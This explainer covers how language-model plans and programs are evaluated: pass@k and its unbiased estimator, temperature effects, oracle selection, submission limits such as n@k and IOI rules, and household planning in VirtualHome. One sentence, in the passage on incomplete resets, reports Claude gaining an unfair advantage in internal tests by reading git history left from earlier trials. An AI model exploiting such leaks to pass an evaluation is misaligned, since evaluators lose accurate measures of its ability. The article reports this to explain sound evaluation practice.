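# One attempt or many: how language-model plans are evaluated, and when repeated trial and error leaks information about the environment

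## What is the difference between sampling several plans and trying several plans?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a household chore and a description of a room, it can write out the steps that a robot or a simulated character should take, usually with somewhat different steps each time. Researchers who want to measure how well a model plans must first decide whether to make it commit to one list of steps or allow it several tries and give credit if any of them works. The same ten lists can fail under the first procedure and succeed under the second. The word "attempt" adds to the confusion because people use it both for writing a plan and for carrying one out.

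The example throughout is a system that must put a mug on the desk without knowing where in the room the mug is. The room has six drawers and six shelves, like the one in a sample prompt from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). In this version, the mug is in drawer 4.

### Why the same request gives different plans

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. An unusual pick early on changes everything after it. For example, once the text reads "go to shelf", the rest of the plan will be about a shelf. A sample is one complete output produced this way.

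The person running the model can make the picks more or less adventurous with a setting called temperature, written *T*. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which *z* stands for a token's score:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model can follow the words "go to" with only "drawer", "shelf" or "desk", which have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Halving the temperature makes the probabilities more unequal, at about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, and doubling it makes them more even, at about 51, 31 and 19 per cent.

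Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the same request often produces different text. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers asked one large model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly, which occasionally changes which token scores highest. When the engineers used software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

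Even with these accidents, ten samples at temperature zero will mostly repeat one plan, so anyone who wants ten different ideas about where the mug is has to raise the temperature. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on one of their smaller models in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. A temperature of 0.2 was best when the model had one sample per problem, and 0.8 was best when it had 100 samples and needed only one to be right.

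Sampling more varied plans, or more of them, does not always help, though. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, describe a competition mathematics problem that a small model solved in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. On the same set of problems, increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at a fixed temperature solved no additional problems. If a model practically never writes "drawer 4", a larger set of plans will not contain it.

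### What it means to carry a plan out

A plan here is a sequence of actions that a model proposes for a task. One plan for putting the mug on the desk is to go to drawer 4, open it, take the mug, go to the desk, and put the mug down. Whether those five steps work depends on the environment, the real or simulated world where the actions take place.

Gymnasium's *Env*, the documentation of a standard programming interface for simulated environments, describes two basic operations. A "step" performs one action and gives the agent its next observation. A "reset" returns the environment to an initial state. An episode is one continuous run from an initial state to the end, and Gymnasium requires a reset before the next one can begin.

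*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a text-based household environment. The agent types a command such as "open drawer 1" and reads a sentence about the result. At the start it receives a list of the places it can walk to, but it has to search them to find the object it needs. After each action, it learns only what that action did and what is in front of it. A failed command returns "Nothing happens". The hidden state is the set of facts about the environment that an agent cannot observe when it commits to a plan. In the mug task, the hidden state that matters is the number on one drawer.

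A plan can fail for reasons unrelated to hidden state. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), a study of household planning in a simulator, scores plans on executability and correctness. A plan is executable if the environment can run it, which rules out taking the mug from a drawer before opening the drawer. A plan is correct if it accomplishes the task. Wandering about the room is executable, but it doesn't fetch the mug. If the mug is in drawer 4, the plan "go to drawer 1, open it, take the mug" fits this scheme poorly, because it is as sensible as the plan for drawer 4 and would have worked in a copy of the room where the mug was in drawer 1.

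That plan fails outright only if the system follows it open-loop, carrying out a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what happens. A closed-loop agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so it could open drawer 1, find no mug, and go on to drawer 2 within a single episode. Agents in ALFWorld work this way, and searching is part of their task.

The difference also affects how samples are counted. An open-loop plan can exist without ever being run, but a closed-loop run requires the agent to act somewhere, because every action depends on a reply. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on repairing real software with tools for browsing and editing the code, and counted each entire back-and-forth session as one sample.

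### Four things inside "k attempts"

Suppose a researcher reports that a system fetched the mug "within ten attempts". The system may have done some or all of these things: sampled more plans, chosen among them, been told whether each one succeeded, and started again from a reset environment after a failure. An evaluator can allow some of these and forbid others.

Sampling open-loop plans takes only computing time, because the model can write ten plans without opening a drawer. Suppose six of them go to drawer 1, two to shelf 1, one to drawer 2 and one to drawer 4. Brown and colleagues define coverage as the share of tasks for which at least one sample is correct. The mug task counts as covered because the right plan is among the ten.

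Choosing among the plans is harder, often much harder. Researchers call drawing k samples and keeping one best-of-k, but the term doesn't specify how the one is chosen. One method that needs little extra computation and no outside help is to average the log probabilities the model gave to the tokens in each plan, then keep the plan with the highest average. In the mug example, this may well favour drawer 1, the place the model names most readily. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats generating a good candidate and recognising it as separate resources, and argues that reliable choice needs a further signal, such as the result of running the candidate or checking it against tests.

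On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. Accuracy improved much less when a majority vote or a learned scorer picked the final answer. The larger of those two improvements was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

To learn the verdict, somebody has to carry out a plan, look at the desk and record success or failure. The verdict should depend on the state of the world, not on the agent's account of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that says it has reserved a flight, where the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. It also matters who receives the verdict. A scorer can run all ten mug plans and note that one worked without telling the model anything. Or the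 scorer can report each of the ten verdicts to the model as it comes, so that the model can take a failure at drawer 1 into account when it writes its next plan.

Resetting means returning the environment to its starting state so that the task can begin again. For the mug, every drawer is shut and the mug is back in drawer 4. Verdicts and resets can occur separately. A system might learn that its plan for drawer 1 failed and have to carry on from there, with the drawer open and the clock running. A scorer might also run ten plans in ten fresh copies of the room without reporting any results to the system. What the reset restores also matters, because if it moved the mug to a random place each time, knowing that drawer 1 had been empty would not help on the next try.

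An incomplete reset can also leak information from one trial to the next. Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment. It reports that in internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (a log of changes to the code) from earlier trials. The equivalent in the mug room would be a few drawers left open from an earlier attempt.

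Jiang and colleagues let an agent play up to three episodes from the same initial state, stopping if it succeeds. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again with a memory of its earlier episodes. They report the result as pass@3. In Chen and colleagues' work on code, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds when all k are graded, and no sample depends on the results of earlier ones. The two measures share a name but aren't directly comparable, because only Jiang and colleagues' agent can learn from its failures between attempts.

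### Ten plans, one graded attempt

A graded attempt is a sample that someone carries out or submits for the verdict that counts. The system can write all ten mug plans, keep the plan for drawer 1 because it has the highest average probability, and submit only that plan to be run in the room. It has then drawn ten samples and made one graded attempt, which fails. A single-attempt evaluation allows one graded attempt per task, however many samples the system drew beforehand. If the scorer instead runs each of the ten plans in a fresh copy of the room, the plan for drawer 4 succeeds and the task counts as solved.

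Chen and colleagues measured the same difference on 164 programming problems, using unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) to grade the solutions. A version of Codex solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one sample each. When they drew 100 samples per problem but tested only the one with the highest average log probability, it solved 44.5 per cent. When they tested all 100 and counted a problem as solved if any sample passed, it solved 77.5 per cent. The first gain required no extra graded attempts, and the remaining 33 points came from using the tests to select among the samples.

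Oracle selection means choosing among samples using the same test results that determine the system's score. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k this way, as the score of a best sample "picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". They add that selection without an oracle matters in practice because a programmer who uses the model for autocompletion has usually written no tests yet and wants to see one suggestion, not a hundred.

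A verifier is anything that judges samples without access to the final verdict, such as a learned scorer or a set of tests that the model wrote for itself. Brown and colleagues also apply the word to the tests that decide the score. Under the narrower definition, whether running a program on tests counts as using a verifier depends on which tests are used. Some of the programming problems include a worked example in the question, and a system that tries its programs on that example is using a verifier. If it tries them on the scoring tests and keeps whichever passes, that is oracle selection.

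Verifiers make mistakes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed set of checks. In the mug example, a verifier could reject any plan that omits opening the drawer. But it would have little basis for choosing between well-formed plans for drawer 1 and drawer 4, beyond general knowledge of where people usually keep mugs.

The difference depends on privileged information, meaning facts about the environment or the grading that the system would not have when it must act. Examples are the scoring tests for a model that writes programs and the mug's location for a planner that has to commit before looking. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which simulated robots do household chores, lists more examples in its *Evaluation and Rules*. During evaluation, a robot may use its own cameras, its depth sensing and its sense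 of its own joints, but not the target object's position, the state of objects or a complete three-dimensional scan of the scene, all of which the simulator could supply. The organisers allow such information during training, so the restriction concerns when a system has a fact as well as which fact it is. The rules for the contest's previous edition set out a separate track for entrants who wanted to use privileged information during evaluation.

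Evaluators of code commonly grade every sample and count a problem as solved if one passes. Some evaluators of embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, forbid this. Huang and colleagues let only one plan per task go forward because they thought repeated trial and error could probe the environment for privileged information. The BEHAVIOR organisers also ask for one run on each arrangement of a room and tell entrants not to combine their best outcomes from different runs, but their stated reason is that the simulator's results can vary between runs.

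## How is pass@k calculated, and what does it take for granted?

The usual measure for code-writing models grew out of work with a stricter rule. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates pseudocode, here a plain-English description of each line of a program, into C++. The problems came from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each had public tests, which the system could use as it worked, and hidden tests, which it never saw. The system had up to 100 trials, and in each it could compile one candidate program and run it on the public tests. It then had to submit a single program, which counted as correct only if it passed both sets of tests.

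A translation model supplied up to 100 versions of every line, each with a probability. The search started with the most probable version of every line and worked down through less probable combinations until a program passed the public tests or the trials ran out. Because 88.7 per cent of failures were compilation errors, the researchers also trained a classifier to guess from the error message which line caused the error, so that the search would use that version of the line less often. The first translation alone succeeded on about 25 per cent of programs (the paper gives both 25.6 and 24.6), and the best method with 100 trials succeeded on 44.7 per cent. On problems that the system had not seen in training, no number of trials could have solved more than 55.2 per cent of programs, because in the rest at least one line had no correct version among its candidates.

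By the definitions above, this is a single-attempt evaluation in which the public tests serve as a verifier. A program that passed the public tests but failed a hidden one counted as a failure, even if the system had 90 trials left.

Later researchers applied the rule more loosely. In *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020) used the same data but described the task as passing all the test cases with "as few submission attempts as possible". They reported the share of problems solved within a budget of attempts and did not mention one final program. Their system solved 55.1 per cent of the problems within 100 attempts, which they compared directly with the earlier 44.7 per cent.

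A year later, Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to Kulal and colleagues and described it as drawing k samples and counting a problem as solved if any of them passes the unit tests. Their description no longer mentioned the single final program. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written problems, the same tests check each sample and decide the score, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A sample that fails one of these tests doesn't lower the score if another sample for the same problem passes them all.

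### From a success rate to pass@k

Suppose that one sample from a model solves a certain problem with probability *p*. If the samples are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from their largest model passes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the formula gives a chance of at least one pass of over 99.9 per cent for the easiest problem, about 84 per cent for the middle one and about 5 per cent for the hardest. With 100 samples, the chance for the hardest rises to 39 per cent.

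In practice nobody knows *p*, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from samples. For each problem, they draw *n* samples, where *n* is larger than *k*, and count how many are correct, *c*. If they drew only *k* samples and recorded whether any passed, the result would depend heavily on luck. They used 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for every *k* up to 100.

The estimate comes from counting groups. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick *k* of the *n* samples, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those groups contain nothing but failures. The share of groups with at least one correct sample is therefore

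$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The score for a whole benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems.

If only A and B are correct among five programs, A to E, then *n* is 5 and *c* is 2. The estimate of pass@2 is the share of possible pairs that contain at least one correct program. Seven of the ten pairs do (all except CD, CE and DE), so the estimate is 70 per cent.

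Putting the observed success rate, 2 out of 5, into the first formula in place of *p* gives 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. This is lower than the result for drawing two different programs, because the formula allows the same program to be drawn twice. After one failure has been drawn, only two of the remaining four programs are failures, but the calculation still uses three out of five.

We can't tell from this example which number is right on average, because we don't know the true *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so that pass@2 is exactly 75 per cent, and many researchers each draw two samples. A quarter will see no correct sample, half will see one, and a quarter will see two. The shortcut gives these groups 0, 75 and 100 per cent, an average of 62.5 per cent across all the researchers. The counting formula gives them 0, 100 and 100, an average of 75.

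The shortcut is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. This happens because the curve 1 − (1 − *x*)^*k* flattens as *x* grows, so a lucky batch of samples raises the result by less than an equally unlucky batch lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when *n* is more than five times *k*. A team using the shortcut could therefore make the same model look better just by drawing more samples.

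Their proof that the counting formula has no such bias is short. Write *q* for 1 − *p*, the chance that one sample fails, and *m* for *n* − *k*, the number of samples outside a group. The number of correct samples follows a binomial distribution, so exactly *j* of them are correct with probability $\binom{n}{j}p^jq^{n-j}$. In that case, the share of groups with nothing but failures is $\binom{n-j}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Multiplying the two and cancelling factorials leaves $\binom{m}{j}p^jq^{n-j}$. Adding this up over every possible *j* gives the average share of failed groups:

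$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{m}{j}p^jq^{n-j}=q^k\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{m}{j}p^jq^{m-j}=q^k$$

The last sum equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of every outcome for the *n* − *k* samples outside the group. The same result follows without algebra because any *k* of the *n* samples are *k* independent draws. Each group therefore fails completely with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and averaging over groups does not change that.

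For one attempt, the counting formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain success rate. When *n* is much larger than *k*, the formula gives nearly the same result as the shortcut. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives both results. Computing the formula directly can involve very large numbers, since there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 samples from 200. Chen and colleagues published a few lines of code that avoid such large numbers by multiplying the ratios one at a time.

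### How many samples, and samples of what?

An estimate of pass@k can be right on average and still be very noisy. If the model in the mug example writes a plan for drawer 4 one time in ten, its true pass@10 is about 65 per cent. A researcher who draws exactly ten plans will estimate 100 per cent if any of them is for drawer 4 and 0 if none is, so the estimates average about 65 per cent over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close to that.

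Averaging over many problems reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that model rankings become unstable when *k* approaches the number of samples drawn, especially on benchmarks with few problems. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case error and concludes that two to four times *k* samples are enough for a stable estimate. With fewer than *k* samples, the formula is undefined because it requires choosing *k* different samples from those drawn. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats that case as an extrapolation problem.

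The samples also have to be independent draws from the same model given the same request. Independent samples can still be identical. In *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?*, Nichols, Davis and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4 often wrote the same program in most or all of its 20 samples for a problem. The formula still holds in that case, but *p* is close to 0 or 1, so further attempts add little. The formula fails when one sample depends on the outcome of another. In SPoC, later trials depended on the errors in earlier ones, so Kulal and colleagues could not have calculated the success rate at a given budget from a single-trial success rate. They measured it by running the search.

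*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder mistake, in which evaluators take a single program and count its test cases as samples. Suppose a program passes eight of its ten tests, and so is incorrect. With *n* = 10, *c* = 8 and *k* = 3, the formula still returns 100 per cent, because any three tests must include at least one that the program passed.

A benchmark's pass@1 also doesn't determine its pass@k. If a model has a *p* of 0.5 on every problem, its pass@1 is 50 per cent and its pass@10 is 99.9 per cent. If *p* is 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest, both scores are 50 per cent. Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. The largest Codex model scored 28.8 per cent on HumanEval with one sample, 46.8 with ten and 72.3 with 100. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have scored about 97 per cent with ten. Its score rose more slowly because *p* was tiny on many problems.

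### Why the best temperature rises with k

That mixture of easy and hard problems also explains why the best temperature for Codex rose from 0.2 with one sample to 0.8 with 100 samples. Chen and colleagues attributed the rise to the greater variety of samples generated at higher temperatures.

*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete. On any single problem, pass@k depends on temperature only through *p*, and 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* always rises when *p* rises. The temperature that gives the highest *p* is therefore best for every *k*, an observation Jeong credits to earlier work by Slocum and colleagues. The best temperature for a benchmark can change with *k* only because the benchmark averages over problems that respond differently to temperature.

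Jeong gives an example with two equally large groups of problems, one easy and one hard. As a temperature setting *t* rises from 0 to 1, the success rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent on the easy problems and rises from 25 to 40 per cent on the hard ones. The best setting for one sample is 0, where the average success rate is 42.5 per cent. The best setting for ten samples is about 0.67, which lowers the average one-sample success rate to 37.5 per cent but raises pass@10 from 97.2 to 99.0 per cent.

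With ten samples and a 60 per cent chance of success on each, an easy problem is nearly certain to be solved at least once, so a somewhat lower success rate hardly matters. The slope of the pass@k formula, *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1), shows how much a small change in *p* affects pass@k. At the cold setting in this example, a small gain in *p* on a hard problem raises pass@10 almost 300 times as much as the same gain on an easy one. The best setting therefore shifts towards one that helps the hard problems.

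In practice, the best temperature often rises with *k*, but it doesn't have to. Jeong constructs a second benchmark on which the best temperature falls as *k* grows, from 1 with a single sample to about 0.72 with three. Four-fifths of its problems benefit so much from a higher temperature that they become the easy ones, and the remaining fifth then needs a lower temperature.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured success at between 16 and 38 temperatures for four models on three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each temperature. On nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. Either the model answered correctly at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or it failed at zero, improved up to some temperature and then declined. They also calculated the best way to divide a budget of samples among several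 temperatures. For at least some budgets, the best division beat any fixed temperature by about 10 per cent, but choosing one temperature to suit the budget recovered much of the gain. The advantage of using several temperatures can be larger on hard problems. Wu and colleagues gained 13.3 points on a 2025 mathematics competition by spreading one small model's samples over several temperatures.

According to Nichols and colleagues, researchers commonly report pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@k for larger *k* at 0.8. When a table of results combines scores this way, a user who runs the model at one temperature shouldn't expect to get both.

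### What choosing by the final tests is worth

Chen and colleagues call the pass@k curve the "theoretical best performance obtained using an oracle". Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 44.5 per cent of HumanEval problems when the most probable of 100 samples was submitted, and 77.5 per cent when an oracle chose the sample.

The definition of "most probable" mattered. For Codex-S, choosing the program with the highest average log probability per token beat random choice by 11.6 points on average. Choosing the one with the highest summed log probability could do slightly worse than random. Every extra token lowers the sum, so this method favours short programs whether or not they are right. Using a second model to judge how well the original task description could be recovered from each program beat random choice but not the average log probability.

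Filtering samples with a few public tests can work far better than either method. APPS is a collection of 10,000 programming problems, half of them for testing, and each problem description includes three examples of input and correct output. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per problem from Codex, kept only those that gave the correct output for all three examples, and graded one or five of those on the full tests. The table compares the percentage of problems solved this way with the percentage solved when every sample drawn is graded.

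| Samples drawn | Samples graded | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.65 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.20 | 2.04 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 25.02 | 3.70 | 3.23 |
| 1,000 | 1, after filtering | 22.78 | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 5, after filtering | 24.52 | 3.23 | 3.08 |

One filtered submission solved 22.78 per cent of the introductory problems, while 100 unfiltered submissions solved 20.20 per cent. The comparison isn't quite even, since the filtered submission was chosen from 1,000 samples, but grading all 1,000 would have added only 2.24 points. Filtering with the three examples in the task description therefore achieved most of what an oracle could have, and it was fair because anyone who reads the task has those examples.

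These results are from 2021, and present-day models score far higher. The contrast with HumanEval still matters because it shows that the value of an oracle depends on what other methods are available for choosing among samples. Choosing by average log probability scored 33 points below the oracle, whereas choosing with three worked examples scored about two points below.

### When the tests are wrong

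All of these figures depend on the tests being right. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) checked this by hand in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem. Despite passing every test, 30 per cent of the programs were wrong on HumanEval and 60 per cent on APPS.

Grading more samples makes this worse, because each sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass a weak test. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but each of its programs has a 1 per cent chance of passing the tests by accident. The problem will count as solved 1 per cent of the time with one sample and 63 per cent of the time with 100. A high pass@100 can therefore be due partly to wrong programs that passed the tests.

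Li and colleagues built a new dataset, CodeContests, with more tests. They altered existing test inputs, ran 30 correct human solutions on each altered input, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of wrong programs among those that passed fell to 4 per cent. However, 46 per cent of the accepted programs were either wrong or too slow for a real contest.

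### Limiting the number of submissions

AlphaCode, the DeepMind system that Li and colleagues were testing, could draw up to a million programs per problem. Under pass@k, all of them would go to the hidden tests, but in a programming contest each wrong submission incurs a penalty. So the researchers defined n@k, in which a system draws *k* samples, may submit *n* of them, and solves the problem if any submission passes. (In the formula for estimating pass@k, *n* was the number of samples drawn.)

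The system may choose its submissions by any method that uses only what a contestant would have, such as the examples in the problem statement. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every sample, and it sets an upper limit on what any method of choosing can achieve. For the mug, running only the most probable of ten plans is 1@10, and running all ten is 10@10. Submitting the best of 1,000 filtered Codex samples is 1@1000.

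Li and colleagues mostly used ten submissions, to imitate contest penalties and to stop systems from trying the hidden tests "an unreasonable number of times". AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed the examples in the problem statement, which removed about 99 per cent. Thousands could still remain, so it grouped programs that behaved alike on further inputs written by another model, and submitted one from each of the largest groups.

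With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved 21.0 per cent of the validation problems when it drew 1,000 samples for each and 34.2 per cent when it drew a million. The number of graded attempts stayed the same, so the gain came from the extra sampling. When the researchers skipped the filtering and picked ten programs at random, drawing more samples did not help. Even with filtering and grouping, the solve rate was well below the upper limit set by pass@k.

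In ten simulated Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3 per cent of entrants when limited to ten submissions per problem, and it used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, but with the usual penalties for wrong answers, it ranked within the top 48.8 per cent and used 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Each contest had more than 5,000 entrants, so this was a gain of over 270 places.

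The limit made a much larger difference in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company entered its o1-ioi system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest with six problems worth 600 points in total. Contestants may make up to 50 submissions per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts. The system generated 10,000 programs for every subtask and chose which to submit using public tests, tests it had written itself and a learned scorer. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

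OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection method. The score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model was the same, so the change from a middling result to a gold medal came only from the submission rule. Reporting the higher score in a headline without stating the limit would have misled anyone who knew the contest.

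A newer model, o3, later scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. The model had also learned to test and correct its own code before finishing a sample, so some of the trial and error now happened within a sample, where the submission limit doesn't apply.

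A system limited to 50 submissions can still learn from the verdicts. OpenAI's o1-ioi stopped submitting to a subtask once it had full marks there, and it ranked a group of similar programs lower after each submission from that group. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a similar procedure with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. On the 2025 problems, the system in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran up to 50 rounds per subtask. In each round, the model received the official verdicts on its earlier submissions before writing 40 new programs. The system reached a gold-medal score of 439.28.

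IOI rules permit this, and human contestants do the same when they revise a program after a failed submission. But the result is no longer pass@k as Chen and colleagues defined it. Each round depends on earlier verdicts, so the formula can't predict the score from a count of correct samples.

### When grading every sample is reasonable

Chen and colleagues graded all their samples because programmers rarely get code right the first time. They argued that drawing many samples and keeping one that works approximates the usual cycle of writing, testing and fixing. The likeness is loose, because a programmer learns from each failure, while independent samples are generated without that feedback. Still, the method fits one common situation well, in which a developer writes tests for a function before the function exists, asks a model for 50 versions, runs them all overnight and keeps one that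 passes. That developer has the "oracle", and pass@50 measures the chance that at least one version will pass.

The case for pass@k depends on having the tests before choosing a program. Orly and colleagues likewise recommend it mainly for tasks with an automatic check, such as unit tests or a formal proof. Nichols and colleagues consider pass@1 the most useful figure for ordinary users because it matches how people use these models, and they reserve larger values of *k* for studying harder problems.

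Failed runs also have to be harmless and use few resources. Chen and colleagues ran every generated program inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it could not alter the host machine or reach the network beyond what the experiment needed. They also reran the checks several times on the problems they collected for training, and removed any problem where earlier runs changed later results. With both precautions, the hundredth program starts from the same conditions as the first, and 99 failures use up only computing time. A developer whose program sends emails or changes a live database has to build a safe copy of that system before trying 100 versions.

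## Why did a 2022 study of household planning allow only one plan to be tried?

A developer can check a program with a set of tests, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen finds out whether its plan works by carrying it out. Huang and colleagues studied a situation closer to the robot's when they asked whether a language model could plan household chores using only what it had learned from text. Following the work on Codex, they drew many samples, but they ran only one plan per task in the simulator. They wrote that repeated trial and error is "equivalent to probing the environment for privileged information" and did not consider it viable in their setting.

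They make this argument in passing and run no experiment on it, so its strength depends on the details of the setting.

### Chores in a simulated home

The tasks came from *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a collection of household activities and a simulator. Paid online workers described things people do at home, then turned the descriptions into programs made of blocks, using an interface adapted from Scratch, a coding tool for children. A program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down, and watch. The collection contains 2,821 programs, which average 11.6 steps each. In the simulator, a character carries out the steps in a furnished home. The first version had six homes, with an average of 357 objects each.

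The programs cover 292 tasks. Huang and colleagues set aside 88 at random for testing, drew worked examples from the other 204, and ran the plans in seven scenes. The model received the name of a task, such as "make breakfast", and an example of another task with its human-written plan. It did not receive a list of the objects in the home or a picture of the rooms, and the simulator gave it no feedback as it wrote. The plans were therefore open-loop, and everything specific to the scene was hidden state.

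The simulator can reject a plan for two reasons. The words of a step may match no action or object that the simulator supports, or a step's precondition may not hold, as when the plan takes milk from a fridge that is still shut. Executability is the percentage of plans that avoid both problems, averaged over the 88 tasks and seven scenes.

The simulator cannot check whether a list of steps amounts to making breakfast, so people read the plans and judged whether each would complete its task. They must have judged even plans the simulator could not run, because one model scored almost 78 per cent on correctness although fewer than 8 per cent of its plans were executable.

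Human ratings take time and money, so for further comparisons the researchers used a similarity score from Puig and colleagues. The score is the length of the longest series of steps that two plans share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer plan. If a person's plan for the mug has five steps, the model's plan has six, and four steps match in order, the score is 4/6, or about 67 per cent.

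This is a rough guide at best, because people plan the same activity in very different ways. Puig and colleagues compared the human programs for each activity with one another and found an average similarity of 40 per cent for watching television, 26 per cent for making coffee and 4 per cent for cleaning. Reviewers of 100 human programs also found that only 64 per cent were complete, while 28 per cent lacked a minor step and 8 per cent lacked a crucial one.

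### From ten samples to one plan

In the simplest version of their method, Huang and colleagues drew up to ten plans for a task and kept the one with the highest mean log probability, as the Codex researchers had done with programs. For a plan *X* made of *n* tokens, this score is

$$P_\theta(X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. The score depends on the product of these probabilities, adjusted for length. A two-token plan with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 ties with one that has 0.6 and 0.6, since both products are 0.36.

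This calculation uses nothing from the simulator, so it doesn't break the rule. But it can't correct the wording of a plan, which was a common cause of failure. A model might write "fetch my mug out of the drawer" where the simulator accepts only "grab mug". The researchers therefore used a second, smaller language model to translate each step into a permitted action. This model turns a phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The program compared each step's embedding with those of 47,522 permitted actions and replaced the step with the closest match.

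Translating a finished plan can go wrong when one step contains two actions. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (Gramopadhye and Szafir, 2022) gives the example of "grab a shampoo bottle and get in the shower", which matches no single action in VirtualHome. If the translation keeps only the first half, the later steps still depend on the character being in the shower.

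Huang and colleagues dealt with this by translating each step before the model wrote the next. They drew several candidates for the step and then chose the permitted action with the highest combined score:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\left[\max_{\hat a}\; C\big(f(\hat a),f(a)\big)+\beta\, P_\theta(\hat a)\right]$$

In this formula, *â* is a candidate step in the model's own words, *a* is a permitted action, *f* turns each into an embedding, and *C* measures how similar the embeddings are. The second term is the mean log probability, weighted by *β*. The method added the chosen action to the plan and to the text that the model was continuing. In the shower example, the model would now be given only "grab shampoo" and could write getting into the shower as the next step. The plan ended when no candidate scored above a set threshold.

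This step-by-step correction deals only with wording. The simulator does not run anything until the plan is finished, so the model keeps writing as before even if the plan requires an open fridge and the fridge is shut. Finally, the method picked a worked example for each task by choosing, from the stock of 204 tasks, the one whose name was closest in meaning to the new task's name.

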